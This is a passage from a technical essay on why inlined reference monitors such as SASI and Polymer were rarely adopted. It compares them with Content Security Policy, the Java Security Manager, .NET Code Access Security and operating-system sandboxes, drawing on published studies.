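Very few organisations wrote a policy for SASI or Polymer, so there is no field record of how well they wrote them. A useful comparison is Content Security Policy (CSP), which lets a website specify which scripts browsers may run on its pages. Its main purpose is to limit cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets their own script into someone else's page. As with the permission files of Java's Security Manager, somebody at each site has to work out what the application legitimately needs. But browsers already contain the enforcement code, so a site needs no rewriter and can turn the policy on by sending one line of text with each page.

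*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) examined a search engine's index of roughly 100 billion pages and found CSP on 1,680,867 hosts, which used 26,011 distinct policies. Of the policies that tried to restrict scripts, 94.68% were ineffective. The policies on 99.34% of the hosts with CSP gave no benefit against cross-site scripting.

Many of the failures came from lists that were too broad. A typical policy listed the outside domains from which a page could load scripts. Of the 15 domains that policies most often approved, 14 also hosted something an attacker could use to run scripts of their choice. To write a safe list, a site's developers would have needed to know everything available on each domain they approved, including material their pages never used. This is much like having to know every method in Java's libraries that opens a file.

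In *Complex Security Policy?*, Roth, Barron and colleagues (2020) used the Internet Archive to follow 10,000 highly ranked domains over several years, and described site operators' long struggle to restrict scripts without breaking their pages. They also contacted and surveyed operators. Many had given up on CSP because of its complexity, often without realising that other parts of it, such as control over which sites may embed a page, were easy to use.

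CSP supports part of the case that the difficulty of writing policies held inlined monitors back. Although every browser already enforced CSP, most sites that tried to restrict scripts did not manage to write a policy that worked, and some operators gave up. But more than 1.6 million hosts did adopt CSP in some form. Evidently, difficult policies do not stop people from deploying a mechanism that takes almost no effort to switch on, though the mechanism may then do very little. Polymer required a modified set of Java libraries and a special class loader before the first policy could run, so a site had to do more work at the start for protection that depended on the same kind of list.

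Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed dropping most of the list. A site would instead put a fresh random value in each page's policy and on each script that the site itself had placed on the page. The browser would run scripts that carried the value, along with any scripts that those scripts loaded. Developers would no longer have to judge whole domains, and much of the policy would become a general rule that browsers could apply the same way everywhere. That would bring it closer to the fixed policies that had succeeded in compilers.

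## What breaks when the platform changes?

A monitor's list of methods can be complete for only one version of a library. Maintainers keep adding methods and rearranging the code behind existing ones, usually without knowing that a monitor depends on them. Some changes break the program or the monitor, and users complain, but others leave both apparently working while part of the policy no longer applies.

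### New methods and new instructions

In 1999, Erlingsson and Schneider published a policy that forbids a program from sending after it has read a file. The policy recognises a read only when the Java instruction invokevirtual calls FileInputStream.read. Java 7, released in 2011, added the java.nio.file package, which includes several methods that read a file without calling FileInputStream. A program that used them could read a private file and then send it while the policy's automaton stayed in its start state.

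Java 7 also introduced a new instruction for calling methods, invokedynamic. Since Java 8, programmers can write `file::read` to pass the read method to other code, and the compiler translates this into invokedynamic and a reference to the method. The application's bytecode then contains no invokevirtual call to read for SASI's rewriter to find, because the JVM generates that call in a new class while the program runs. SASI's Java policies already had to forbid dynamic class loading and reflection for similar reasons. Forbidding invokedynamic as well would stop many ordinary modern programs from running.

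A rewriter can also fail more obviously. Each major Java release raises the version number stored in compiled classes, and tools that edit bytecode commonly reject classes with a version they don't support. This is inconvenient but safe, unless the site responds by running the program without the monitor.

### Library code that moves

Monitoring a low-level method that many others call gives some protection against additions to the library, because a new convenience method will probably call it too. But the low-level method is an internal detail, so the next release might send some public methods through different code. The policy would then miss calls to those methods without any error message.

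Vanoverberghe and Piessens chose to monitor the high-level methods that the application calls directly. They point out that application developers can find it hard to tell which low-level operations a high-level method performs. A policy writer might also want to allow a logging method while forbidding other access to files. Public methods are less likely to change than low-level operations, since so many programs depend on them, but every new public method is a possible gap in the policy. A policy writer therefore has to accept exposure either to changes in low-level operations or to new public methods.

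Polymer's approach also required a rewritten copy of Java's core libraries before the JVM started. Every Java update, including security fixes, replaces those libraries, so someone has to run the rewriter again and confirm that Java still starts. Until then, the site must run either the old libraries or unmonitored ones. In 2017, Java 9 replaced rt.jar, the archive that had held the core classes, with a different format, so a tool built to rewrite that archive would have needed changes to work at all. Vanoverberghe and Piessens note that some mobile devices keep the libraries in read-only memory, where they can't be rewritten.

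### Calls that run a different method from the one they name

To leave the libraries alone, Vanoverberghe and Piessens put the checks in the application, immediately before each call. They worked with the bytecode of .NET, Microsoft's counterpart to the Java platform. This creates a new problem, because object-oriented languages often decide which method to run only when the call happens. The same thing occurs in Java:

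```
InputStream in = new FileInputStream("private.txt");
in.read();
```

The compiled call refers to InputStream.read, but FileInputStream.read overrides that method and runs instead. A rewriter that searches the application for FileInputStream.read will miss this call. Erlingsson and Schneider's printed policy has this gap.

Vanoverberghe and Piessens' remedy requires a policy that lists a method to also list every method it overrides. Before any call to InputStream.read, the rewriter then adds a check that tests the object's actual type to find the right rule.

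An untrusted program can also use inheritance to call a monitored method under a name that the policy writer could not have listed. If the program defines a class, MyStream, that inherits the read method from FileInputStream, its calls will name MyStream.read. Vanoverberghe and Piessens forbid an application from inheriting a monitored method without overriding it. The rewriter can repair such a program by giving MyStream a read method that calls FileInputStream.read, so the listed name appears in the code again.

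.NET also has delegates, objects that hold a set of methods and run all of them when the program calls the delegate. An attacker could hide a forbidden method in one, so wherever the program obtains a reference to a monitored method, the rewriter substitutes a reference to a new method that performs the check first.

Vanoverberghe and Piessens argue that, with these measures, their rewriter achieves complete mediation in a simplified model of .NET, one without interfaces or multithreading. The argument also depends on the libraries never giving the application a delegate that already contains a monitored method. This was true of the methods Vanoverberghe and Piessens had considered, but a later release could make it false without changing any existing method. A release could also add a subclass with its own version of a monitored method. The inserted type tests would not cover the new class,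 so they would apply its parent's rule. Someone would have to revisit the policy and rewrite the application again, even though the application had not changed.

### Assumptions about the compiler

The x86 version of SASI depended on the gcc compiler. Erlingsson and Schneider assumed that a program would behave the same with extra instructions inserted, that it never modified its own code, and that its variables and jump targets were confined to the labels gcc had identified. They also relied on gcc to keep the frame pointer, a register that programs use to find local variables, pointing into the stack, where those variables are stored. This last assumption let them leave out many checks, but they called it "a questionable trade-off", since a flaw in the compiler could become a flaw in the monitor. They said they had made it only for a fair comparison with MiSFIT, which made the same assumption.

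McCamant and Morrisett used a short C function to show that the similar assumption about the stack pointer was unsafe. They argue that trust in the compiler was misplaced even if the compiler had no bugs, because its safety guarantees are loosely specified and have exceptions. The attack did not require a new version of gcc. SASI relied on something that gcc's developers had never firmly promised, so the assumption could have been wrong on the day of release or after any update.

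PittSFIeld requires a program to check the stack pointer after changing it and before the next jump. A separate verifier then examines the machine code, whatever compiler produced it. If a new compiler arranges code differently, the verifier may reject harmless programs but should not accept dangerous ones.

### Programs that do not survive rewriting

Erlingsson and Schneider were "pleasantly surprised" that their changes did not affect whether programs worked correctly. They credited high-level languages, which discourage programmers from relying on the exact position of code and data in memory. Commercial software breaks more easily. In *Native Software Security Hardening in the Real World*, Xu (2020) describes applying CFI tools to large products with his colleagues, looking for functions that no longer worked, and tracing each failure through the machine code. This took many hundreds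 of person-hours over several years.

The result was ConFIRM, a set of 24 small C++ programs that imitate 20 features of commercial software. Xu ran them with twelve CFI implementations. He counted LLVM's CFI and shadow stack separately, on both Windows and Linux, but his overall scores and the table combine them.

| Tool | Works on | Tests that applied | Program still worked | Program worked and attack failed |
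|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM, Windows | source code | 21 | 21 | 12 |
| LLVM, Linux | source code | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Microsoft Control Flow Guard | source code | 22 | 22 | 13 |
| GCC virtual table verification | source code | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| MCFI | source code | 18 | 11 | 9 |
| πCFI | source code | 18 | 14 | 12 |
| OFI | compiled programs | 24 | 20 | 17 |
| Reins | compiled programs | 24 | 12 | 9 |
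| PathArmor | compiled programs | 19 | 16 | 6 |
| Lockdown | compiled programs | 19 | 14 | 11 |

On average, the programs kept working in 83% of the tests. Xu concludes that the tools were compatible with only about 53% of the features, but that figure is the average for the last column, which also counts a program that ran perfectly as a failure if the attack succeeded.

The four tools from mainstream compilers, at the top of the table, never broke a program, partly because they left awkward cases unchecked. According to Xu, the CFI schemes in LLVM, GCC and Microsoft's compiler all left return addresses unprotected to avoid conflicts with the way C and C++ programs calculate addresses, although LLVM's separate shadow stack covers them. A vendor can ship a partial defence against memory corruption and improve it later, but this is harder to justify for a reference monitor, whose purpose is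 to catch every relevant action.

Callbacks caused several of the failures. A callback is a function whose address a program gives to the operating system so that the system can call it when, say, the user clicks a button. MCFI and πCFI wrongly flagged harmless callbacks as attacks and halted the program. These two and Lockdown also failed when a program loaded a library while running. PathArmor and Reins could not handle C++ exceptions, which let a program abandon several unfinished function calls at once.

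Code that a program generates as it runs was another common problem, because a rewriter working in advance cannot insert checks into it. All four tools for compiled programs failed on a program that unpacked its own compressed code. Xu found such techniques to be more common than researchers had assumed. Microsoft Office, for example, changes the behaviour of certain Windows functions by copying the first five bytes of each function elsewhere and overwriting the originals with a jump to its own code. If a rewriter has put a check at the start of the function, the five bytes may end in the middle of an instruction.

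Programs that read their own code can break because rewriting changes that code. Anti-tampering checks read it specifically to detect such changes. Inserting a check also invalidates a program's digital signature, which covers the exact contents of the file. A rewriter that acts at load time can verify the original signature first. One that works in advance has to leave the program unsigned or sign the new version, in which case users must trust whoever runs the rewriter as well as the original developer.

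Even Windows Notepad was hard to secure without breaking it. Notepad passes objects to Windows libraries, which later call the objects' methods, so some of the calls that need checking are inside libraries that the rewriter cannot modify. Xu says that no CFI system had both preserved and secured all of Notepad's functions before OFI, which he helped to build. OFI gives the Windows library a substitute object that checks each call before passing it on. This added less than 1% to the running time of some common applications, so at least one serious incompatibility could be fixed with little slowdown.

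ConFIRM deliberately collects difficult cases, so its scores do not predict what share of ordinary programs would break. They are also more relevant to monitors for machine code than to Polymer, because Java programs cannot calculate arbitrary addresses or overwrite their own instructions. Still, Xu found most of the features it tests in widely used products such as Chrome, Firefox and Adobe Reader.

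### Protections that rewriting switched off

Rewriting can also remove a defence that the program already had. Modern systems normally let a program write to a page of memory or execute code from it, but not both, so an attacker who writes instructions onto the stack can't run them. On Linux, the standard GNU tools leave the stack non-executable only if every component of the program carries a particular marker. Compilers add the marker automatically, but people who write assembly by hand must add it themselves. A single assembly file without the marker, even an empty one, makes the stack executable.

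In *Too Subtle to Notice*, a 2025 security conference paper, Ye and Hu applied 21 tools that they class as inlined reference monitors to a simple program and checked whether each one made the program's stack executable. Eleven did: four CFI systems, two tools for isolating parts of a program, and five general-purpose rewriters. The mistakes were not all independent, since three of the CFI systems share one code repository and two of the rewriters share another, but eight separate codebases is still a lot for a mistake of this kind among security specialists.

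The three related CFI systems already prevented most jumps to the stack, so an attacker would have had to defeat them before running code there. PathArmor was more exposed because it checks only the last 16 indirect jumps, calls and returns before a sensitive system call. An attacker could run code on the stack to prepare the program's memory, then make 16 legitimate-looking transfers to pass the check.

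The developers had overlooked the GNU marker, which was an established convention, so this was not strictly a case of the platform changing. But Ye and Hu found that the same eleven tools also turned off Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology, a newer hardware defence that requires its own marker. Several of the tools date from 2014 and 2015, before Intel first published the design in 2016, so someone had to add the marker to them later.

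Most of the developers fixed the stack problem or had already done so. PathArmor's developers confirmed the risk but declined to fix it because nobody maintained the code any more. Ye and Hu had also considered testing Google's Native Client, but could not find a good way to build and run it on a modern system.

### Why people depend on platform internals anyway

In *Ad hoc Extensibility and Access Control*, Erlingsson and MacCormick define an ad hoc extension as software that depends on a platform's internals, not just its published interfaces. They don't put inlined monitors in this category, but Polymer's modified core libraries seem to fit. A policy that intercepts only an application's calls to public methods depends much less on internals.

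Erlingsson and MacCormick argue that ad hoc extensions are fundamentally incompatible with strong guarantees of security and reliability. Such an extension may read or change anything, including data that the platform's makers assumed nobody else would touch. A mathematical proof that the platform is secure doesn't solve this, because the proof must leave out implementation details that an extension can depend on.

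The dependence also makes platforms harder to improve. Some Windows programs relied on the order in which the system happened to send them messages, although Microsoft had never clearly defined that order. For ten years, versions of Windows had included a database of settings that changed the order for particular programs to keep them working.

People write these extensions because no platform's makers can anticipate everything users will want. When pop-up advertisements became a nuisance, most web browsers had no official way for an add-on to learn that a page was opening a window, so developers used unofficial ones. Platform makers benefit too, because they can wait to see which extensions become popular and then build in the same features, as later versions of MS-DOS did with long file names and disk compression. A platform that strictly forbade unofficial methods might be more secure,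 but Erlingsson and MacCormick expected that it would end up in a niche market or that users would find ways around the restrictions.

They also concede that, for most practical purposes, testing and problem reports can make ad hoc extensions dependable enough. Their evidence is anti-virus software, which even cautious companies install although it typically depends on platform internals. If breakage alone could keep a product off the market, anti-virus software should have failed too.

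Performance monitoring for Java is a closer comparison. Vendors sell tools that insert measuring code into the bytecode running on customers' servers, and Erlingsson and MacCormick mention an early one from Wily as similar to the architecture they propose. A vendor has to update its tool as Java changes, but it can spread the cost over all its customers. A funded company can bear that maintenance cost, but a university group usually can't once the students have graduated.

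The commercial performance tools are good evidence that bytecode rewriting can survive years of platform changes, but they never had to achieve complete mediation. If a performance tool misses a method after an update, a chart is incomplete until the vendor fixes it, but if a security monitor misses one, an attacker may find it before the vendor does.

### Java's restrictions on agents

These tools usually run as Java agents, which are modules that the JVM loads to inspect and change the bytecode of other classes. Since the mid-2000s, agents have been able to replace the code of methods in most classes that the JVM has already loaded, including core libraries, although they cannot add methods to those classes. This change helped inlined monitors by removing much of the need for Polymer's step of rewriting the libraries before Java started.

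Java's developers have since begun to restrict how agents load. In Java 21, released in 2023, the JVM prints a warning when a tool loads an agent into a running program. JEP 451, the proposal behind the warning, announced that a later release would disallow this by default, though operators could still allow it with a command-line option. The restriction does not apply to agents that the operator specifies when starting the program. A security monitor should load at startup anyway, because it cannot check what the program did before the monitor loaded. The change matters more to engineers who attach diagnostic tools to live servers.

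## What did built-in runtime checks and operating-system sandboxes offer instead?

A company that wanted to restrict a Java program in 2000 could do so without a rewriter. Java had its own permission checks, the Security Manager, and operating systems could confine a whole process. Hardly anyone used the Security Manager to confine ordinary applications, and Java's developers eventually disabled it permanently, so it probably doesn't explain why so few sites tried an inlined monitor. Operating-system sandboxes could help explain it, because they were used much more widely, though mostly with coarser policies than Polymer could express.

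### How stack inspection works

The Security Manager dates from Java 1.0, when web browsers downloaded small Java programs called applets. *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), the proposal to retire it, says its first rule clearly separated code already on the machine, which could do anything, from applets, which could not access files or the network. Java then had only eight packages of core classes, so its developers could feasibly put a check before every sensitive operation.

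The libraries soon grew, and Java 1.2 replaced the single line with separate permissions for each body of code. This raised a new problem, because code from several sources can take part in one operation. Java settles whose permissions count by stack inspection. Whenever one method calls another, the JVM adds a record called a frame to the call stack. Suppose a downloaded game asks an installed library to save a score, and the library tries to write a file. The stack, newest frame first, looks like this:

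```
FileOutputStream constructor   Java's own library    may write any file
ScoreKeeper.save               installed library     may write any file
Game.play                      downloaded applet     may write no files
```

Before opening the file, the constructor calls the Security Manager, which checks the stack frames from newest to oldest and denies access because Game.play lacks the permission. Without this check, an applet could get around its restrictions by having more trusted code act for it.

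Sometimes the library has a good reason to go ahead anyway. ScoreKeeper might need to write to its own log no matter who calls it. It can wrap that operation in a method called doPrivileged, which marks its frame and stops the search there. Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, set out the algorithm, which comes down to this:

```
for each frame, newest first:
    if its code lacks the permission: refuse
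    if its code marked the operation as privileged: allow
allow
```

If the search reached the end of the stack, Sun and Microsoft allowed the operation, while Netscape refused it.

Stack inspection checks only the methods that are still running. *Beyond Stack Inspection*, by Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, gives an example in which class A may write any file and class B has no permissions. A calls B to get a file name, B returns "passwords.txt", and A opens that file for writing. The check succeeds even though B chose the file, because B's frame is no longer on the stack.

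Marking an operation as privileged can be worse, because it hides callers that are still on the stack. In another example from Pistoia and colleagues, a trusted class uses doPrivileged to write to a log file, but keeps the file's name in a variable that any code can change. An untrusted caller can put the name of a password file there, call the logging method and overwrite the passwords. They say their examples represent problems they found in the production code of Eclipse, a Java programming environment, while adapting it to Java's permissions.

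An inlined monitor could catch class B by recording everything that had run. Pistoia and colleagues discuss this approach, called history-based access control, and find that it blocks too much. It would stop a harmless program in which unprivileged code printed a line of text before privileged code opened a file. If the programmer swapped the two calls, the program would work. A policy author therefore still had to find a rule that used the program's history without blocking harmless programs.

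### A check that came free with Java

To turn the Security Manager on, a site started Java with one extra option and supplied a policy file. An entry in the file might look like this:

```
grant codeBase "file:/app/report.jar" {
    permission java.io.FilePermission "/data/-", "read";
};
```

The entry lets the code in report.jar read anything under /data. Whoever writes it doesn't need to know which methods read files, because Java's developers had already put the checks into those methods. They also kept the checks up to date, so no one had to rewrite libraries after each update. For example, the file-reading methods that Java 7 added, which SASI's printed policy would have missed, called the Security Manager from the start.

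An add-on rewriter therefore had to offer something that built-in checks and sandboxes did not. It could enforce rules about a program's history and application events, but this was an advantage only for sites that wanted such rules.

Some of the research did not help make that case. Erlingsson and Schneider used inlined monitors to reproduce stack inspection. Wallach and Felten also reproduced it, by rewriting programs so that every method passes an extra argument carrying the security information to the method it calls. They presented this as a more portable design that gave compilers more freedom to optimise. Both results are good evidence that rewriting was flexible, but a company content with stack inspection already had it without rewriting.

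There is no record of a company comparing the Security Manager with an inlined monitor and choosing the former, so this explanation rests on what the two offered. The Security Manager's own limited use also weakens the explanation, since one would expect wide use if it had taken the market.

### Why Java's developers gave up on it

Mullan says adoption was low for 25 years. Only a handful of applications, including the search engine Elasticsearch, came with policy files that restricted their own behaviour. A few frameworks, such as the web server Tomcat, also supplied policy files, but developers who built on them still had to work out which permissions their own code and its libraries needed. Mullan calls that challenge "practically insurmountable".

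The Java Security Manager's permissions were brittle because they could not express a rule such as "allow everything except reading files outside this directory". A developer who wanted only that restriction had to grant permission to read the directory, then find and grant every other permission the application needed, such as permission to write files. Otherwise the Security Manager would refuse those operations.

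Applications also needed the permissions used by the libraries they called. Stack inspection required every caller to hold the permission, so if a library needed to open a network connection, the application had to have permission to open one too, even if its own code never did. The library's author could prevent this with doPrivileged, but Mullan thinks the rules for using it safely are far more complicated than most developers care to learn. It was easier to grant AllPermission, which switched off the protection for that code.

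Finally, Mullan says the access-control algorithm often slowed programs unacceptably, which is why Java left the Security Manager off by default for programs started from the command line. That default gave library authors less reason to support it. Developers also had few tools to help them work out which permissions a program needed.

Inlined monitors did not share all of these faults. Polymer ignored any method that the policy didn't list, so a developer could write a rule about reading files and leave the rest of the program alone. Polymer's policies also didn't have to use stack inspection, so permissions didn't have to spread to callers. Brittleness and the spread of permissions are reasons the Security Manager failed, but they don't necessarily apply to every inlined monitor.

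Mullan and Buckley, in *JEP 486*, the later proposal to disable the Security Manager permanently, describe what it cost to maintain:

- Over 1,000 methods had to check for permission when the Security Manager was on.
- Over 1,200 methods had to raise their own privileges. A program that may not read files can still ask for the local time, for example, and Java's time code must then use its own permission to read the time-zone database.
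- Java's developers had written about 4,000 tests for the Security Manager since Java 1.0.
- Disabling it would let them delete over 50,000 lines of code, including tests.

They also had to audit every new method with the Security Manager in mind, although very few applications turned it on. In Mullan and Buckley's experience, most of the applications that did turn it on granted all permissions to their code.

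The figure of 1,000 methods also suggests how long a full list for an inlined monitor might have been. At the 99% success rate assumed earlier, a policy author who had to find 1,000 methods would miss ten on average. A particular site might need a shorter list, because many of the methods guard resources it might not care about, and a policy could cover some of the others by monitoring an internal method they share. But Java's developers needed a permanent team with access to all the source code to keep their version of the list complete.

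Java 17, released in 2021, began to print warnings when a program used the Security Manager. Java 18 stopped programs from installing one at run time unless the user explicitly allowed it. From Java 24 on, released in 2025, the JVM will not start if someone tries to enable the Security Manager, so administrators cannot go on believing that a policy file protects their site.

### The applet exception

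The Security Manager was heavily used for applets, where the browser applied a standard set of restrictions and the user wrote no policy. It went largely unused when developers had to write policies for their own applications. Control-flow integrity and Polymer show a similar contrast, since the former has fixed policies and the latter has policies written by each site. The Security Manager allows a cleaner comparison because its enforcement code was much the same in both cases.

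The comparison is imperfect because an applet came from a stranger's website, so there was an obvious reason to confine it, whereas a company usually chose the code on its own servers. Mullan writes that browsers had stopped running applets by the later years, and that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous types of software flaw on a 2020 industry list. Many attacks by then used malicious data, such as a crafted XML document, without any malicious program.

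The count of 19 somewhat understates what the Security Manager could do. It could limit the damage after an attacker exploited a flaw, even one it might not have prevented. Developers who disagreed with its removal emphasized this.

### Objections to the removal

Firmstone argues in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security* that most Java programs depend on other people's libraries, and that there should be limits on which files these libraries can read and where they can send data. Without the Security Manager, each library has all the rights of the process it runs in. An attacker who breaks in through one flaw could then load new code and do anything the process is allowed to do.

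Firmstone also thinks that Java's developers gave up on problems with known solutions. He recommends a tool that records the permissions a program uses and writes them into a policy file. The developer must then read the file and delete anything suspicious, such as a library's connection to an unknown address. To reduce the slowdown, he points to a replacement for what he calls Java's "horribly slow" policy provider, the component that looks up permissions. He gives no measurements, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown the replacement would remove.

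Yet his account of ordinary developers agrees with Mullan's. He says most of them give up when they discover how hard it is to work out the permissions, and the most determined give up when they see the effect on performance. He also advises keeping a separate policy file for each Java release, because the same tasks need different permissions in different releases. Java's developers maintained the mechanism, but platform changes could still break a site's policy.

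Apache NetBeans' *JEP 411*, a blog post from the developers of another Java programming environment, objects for different reasons. NetBeans runs plug-ins and libraries that it doesn't control, and one of them might call System.exit, which shuts down the whole program. The developers used a custom Security Manager to block such calls, to detect unnecessary disk access in tests, and to warn about obsolete features in the program itself. They say they did not use it to guarantee security. Their complaint is good evidence that the hooks were useful, and it tends to support Mullan's claim that few people relied on them for protection.

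In 2021 Mullan proposed creating alternatives for such uses. Mullan and Buckley report that Java's developers designed and prototyped several, then decided that people's requirements varied too much to justify any of them. Mullan and Buckley advise those who need to intercept calls to rewrite code instead, and they include a short Java agent that does this. As the JVM loads each application class, the agent replaces every direct call to System.exit with code that raises an error.

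The agent is a small inlined monitor with a familiar gap, since a program can also shut itself down by calling Runtime.exit, which the agent doesn't look for. Mullan and Buckley offer it as an example of interception, not as a security tool, and warn that truly malicious code has many ways around this kind of check. Still, the removal of the Security Manager created a need that inlining could fill, and Elasticsearch and OpenSearch both later wrote their own inlined checks.

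Mullan and Buckley are not neutral. The Security Manager made extra work for Java's maintainers every time they changed a library, and Mullan writes that they were "no longer willing to bear" the burden. The proposals contain no count of the sites that used it. They report that the warnings in Java 17 provoked hardly any discussion, but sites that depended on the Security Manager may have stayed on older releases, as Mullan and Buckley expect cautious ones to do. The claim of low use is more convincing because Firmstone, who wanted to keep the Security Manager, describes developers abandoning it for much the same reasons.

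### Microsoft's Code Access Security

Microsoft built a similar mechanism into .NET and also withdrew it. Code Access Security (CAS) gave each component permissions based on where it came from, and checked them by inspecting the stack. InfoQ's *Microsoft is Dropping Code Access Security in .NET 4.0* (2009) lists complaints much like those about Java. Developers got little or no warning when they applied the rules wrongly. Administrators had to set permissions by hand for applications that rarely listed what they needed, and repeat this for each version of .NET.

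CAS also gave a program different permissions when it ran from a shared network drive than when it ran from the local disk, and it did not apply at all to programs compiled to ordinary machine code instead of .NET bytecode. Microsoft came to think that .NET was the wrong place to restrict programs that users launched directly, because those users had already decided to trust the programs with their Windows accounts, and a restriction in Windows itself would cover every kind of program.

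Microsoft withdrew Code Access Security (CAS) in stages, which press reports tended to blur. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes in Code Access Security*, .NET 4 removed the policy system and kept the rest of CAS, although InfoQ wrote that stack inspection was "no more". Programs that users started themselves now ran with full trust. Microsoft's *New Security Model* (2009) predicted that most people wouldn't notice, since their programs probably ran that way already.

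In .NET 4, Microsoft kept the arrangement in which a host, such as a database server or a browser, chose the permissions for code that it loaded. It also supplied a method that returned a standard set of permissions for hosts to use. This arrangement didn't require users or administrators to write policy, and, as with Java applets, it outlasted the one that did.

Microsoft no longer supports Code Access Security (CAS) in current versions of .NET, because code could gain extra privileges in too many ways and because CAS complicated matters for applications that never used it. The older .NET Framework still includes CAS, but Microsoft will not patch ways of escaping its restrictions, according to Microsoft's *Code Access Security Policy Compatibility and Migration*. Developers should instead use operating-system boundaries, such as containers, virtual machines or separate user accounts.

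The .NET case is weaker evidence than a fully independent case would be, because CAS and the Security Manager shared the same basic design and so were likely to share its faults. Mullan also cites the end of CAS as part of the case for dropping the Security Manager. But Microsoft and Java's developers both had full control of their platforms and years to fix the problems, and neither found a fix worth the effort.

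### What the kernel can and cannot see

Java's developers and Microsoft both advised their users to rely on the operating system, which offers several kinds of sandbox. On Linux, seccomp limits the system calls a process may make, and AppArmor applies a profile that lists the files and network access a program may have. The macOS App Sandbox confines an application to its own data unless its developer declares that it needs more, such as network access. A container gives a group of processes their own view of the file system and network, usually with a system-call filter as well.

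Operating-system sandboxes act on requests to the kernel, whatever language a program is written in, and there are only a few hundred system calls to consider instead of thousands of library methods. That makes complete mediation much easier to achieve. But system calls give little information about many events that matter to a user, such as those in an email client.

| What happens in the client | What the kernel sees |
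|---|---|
| The client starts another program | A request to run a named program |
| The user opens a message with an attachment | A read from the mailbox file, like hundreds of others |
| The client sends a message to two people | Encrypted bytes on a connection to the mail server |
| A picture library reads a private key | A file read by the process, with nothing to show that the library asked for it |

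A sandbox can easily stop the client from starting other programs. It can't prompt the user to confirm each message's recipients, as Bauer and colleagues' email policy did, because it can't identify them. It also can't give the picture library fewer rights than the rest of the client, as Firmstone wanted to do for Java libraries. Its rules apply to the whole process, so the picture library gets network access if any other part needs it.

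Rules that depend on a program's earlier actions are difficult for a different reason. A kernel could record a process's actions, but a seccomp filter checks each system call separately. A process can add stricter filters as it runs, so a cooperative program could read its files and then give up network access. Even a perfect record would be of limited use for a Java program, because the JVM reads many files before the application starts. A rule that banned sending after any read would block every Java program that used the network.

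The table compares the three approaches for a site that wants to restrict a Java application.

| | Inlined monitor such as Polymer | Java Security Manager | Operating-system sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | A single method call | One body of code, such as a library | Usually a whole process or group of processes |
| Knowledge of application events | Any method call the author lists | Java's built-in checks, plus any that developers add to their own code | Only requests that reach the kernel |
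| History | Whatever the policy records | Only calls that are still on the stack | Little in the standard tools, though a process can give up rights as it runs |
| Languages covered | Those the rewriter supports | Java bytecode | All |
| Effort of a first useful policy | List the methods, write the rules, rewrite the libraries | Find and grant every permission the program needs | Often small, with a default profile or a switch that removes the network; a tight profile takes much more |
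| Who maintains the mechanism | The rewriter's authors | Java's developers, until Java 24 | The developers of the operating system |

An inlined monitor does better in the first three rows, which determine what a policy can express, and worse in the last three, which determine how much work a site must do before it gets any protection. Mullan and Buckley say that operating-system sandboxes, unlike the Security Manager, are widely adopted and relatively easy to learn. They were arguing for the Security Manager's removal and cite no figures, but much of the ease comes from a useful starting point. An administrator who knows nothing about a Java server's libraries can still run it in a container that has no access to the rest of the machine's files.

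### Speed and protection from the program

Inlined checks are faster than a monitor in a separate process, as researchers claimed, but this advantage matters much less against a filter like seccomp. The program already has to enter the kernel to make a system call, so the filter can run there without another switch.

Some monitoring has nevertheless moved back into the program for speed. Sturm, Schelfhout and colleagues say in *Secpoline* that engineers increasingly intercept system calls from inside the process, because switching out of it has become too slow for programs that make very many calls. They tested a database proxy, a program that sits between an application and its database, and found that running it inside the application instead of separately raised throughput by roughly 50%.

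A compromised program can attack a monitor that shares its memory. Engineers often load such monitors as shared libraries, and Sturm and colleagues describe how a program could redirect the monitor to the wrong code by altering the data that the system uses to find a library's functions. Their own design keeps the monitor in memory that the processor protects from the rest of the program. C lacks the type rules that protected SASI's Java version, so for C programs a kernel sandbox is often the simpler way to get a monitor that the program cannot tamper with.

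### When the sandboxes arrived

Competition from operating-system sandboxes can explain only part of the low adoption, because the sandboxes that Mullan and Buckley recommend were mostly unavailable when companies might first have adopted Naccio or Polymer. SASI and Naccio appeared in 1999 and Polymer in 2005. AppArmor joined the main version of the Linux kernel in 2010, Apple introduced the App Sandbox for the Mac in 2011, and Linux gained programmable seccomp filters in 2012. Docker, which made containers popular, followed in 2013. Some older tools did exist, such as FreeBSD's jails from 2000.

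Competition from sandboxes better explains why nobody revived the general monitors later. By the time Java's developers wanted to remove the Security Manager, they could tell users to run the whole JVM in a container. A company that could do that had less reason to pay for a commercial version of Polymer.

### Splitting a program into parts

Operating-system sandboxes were less successful when developers tried to use them for finer policies. A developer can divide a program into processes and give each one only the rights it needs. The remote-login program OpenSSH does this so that the part that handles users who haven't yet logged in has few privileges. This technique, called compartmentalization, can provide some of what the Security Manager was meant to provide, namely different rights for different parts of one application.

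In *SoK: Software Compartmentalization* (2025), Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues reviewed 211 research efforts and 61 deployed systems to find out why compartmentalization is still uncommon. They also ran a keyword search for signs of separated privileges in the source code of 1,520 popular applications in the Debian Linux distribution. Fewer than 56 of them, under 4%, had a compartmentalized design. The search could have missed some, but probably too few to change the overall result. More than 40 of the programs in their collection came from a single project, the security-focused operating system OpenBSD.

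Their survey leaves out containers and sandboxes around whole applications, so it doesn't contradict Mullan and Buckley's claim that those are widely used. But it weakens the idea that policies succeed once the operating system enforces them. The kernel had provided separate processes for decades, free and in every language, and most developers still did not use them to divide their programs.

Lefeuvre and colleagues found several obstacles to compartmentalizing software, some of which had little to do with policy. Passing data between compartments takes time. Microsoft separated the graphics system from the rest of Windows NT in the 1990s but soon reversed the decision because it hurt performance. Developers also have to check everything that crosses a boundary, or a compromised compartment can cause a more privileged one to act on its behalf. Researchers have found flaws of this kind in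 OpenSSH, Firefox and Chrome.

But they also conclude that creating and maintaining safe policies is still too hard for most developers. People had drawn the boundaries entirely by hand in all of the 61 deployed systems except Firefox, which uses a tool from a research project to isolate some of its libraries. Nearly all of the systems had no more than two or three compartments. Even experts got policies wrong. OpenSSH's system-call filter was at times so strict that it broke the program, and its developers had to allow a call they had left out.

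One of their recommendations is to develop methods that need no policy from application developers. Library developers, for example, could design a shared library so that any program can isolate it without extra work. They would do the difficult part once for every application that uses the library.

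## Who was supposed to write and maintain the policy?

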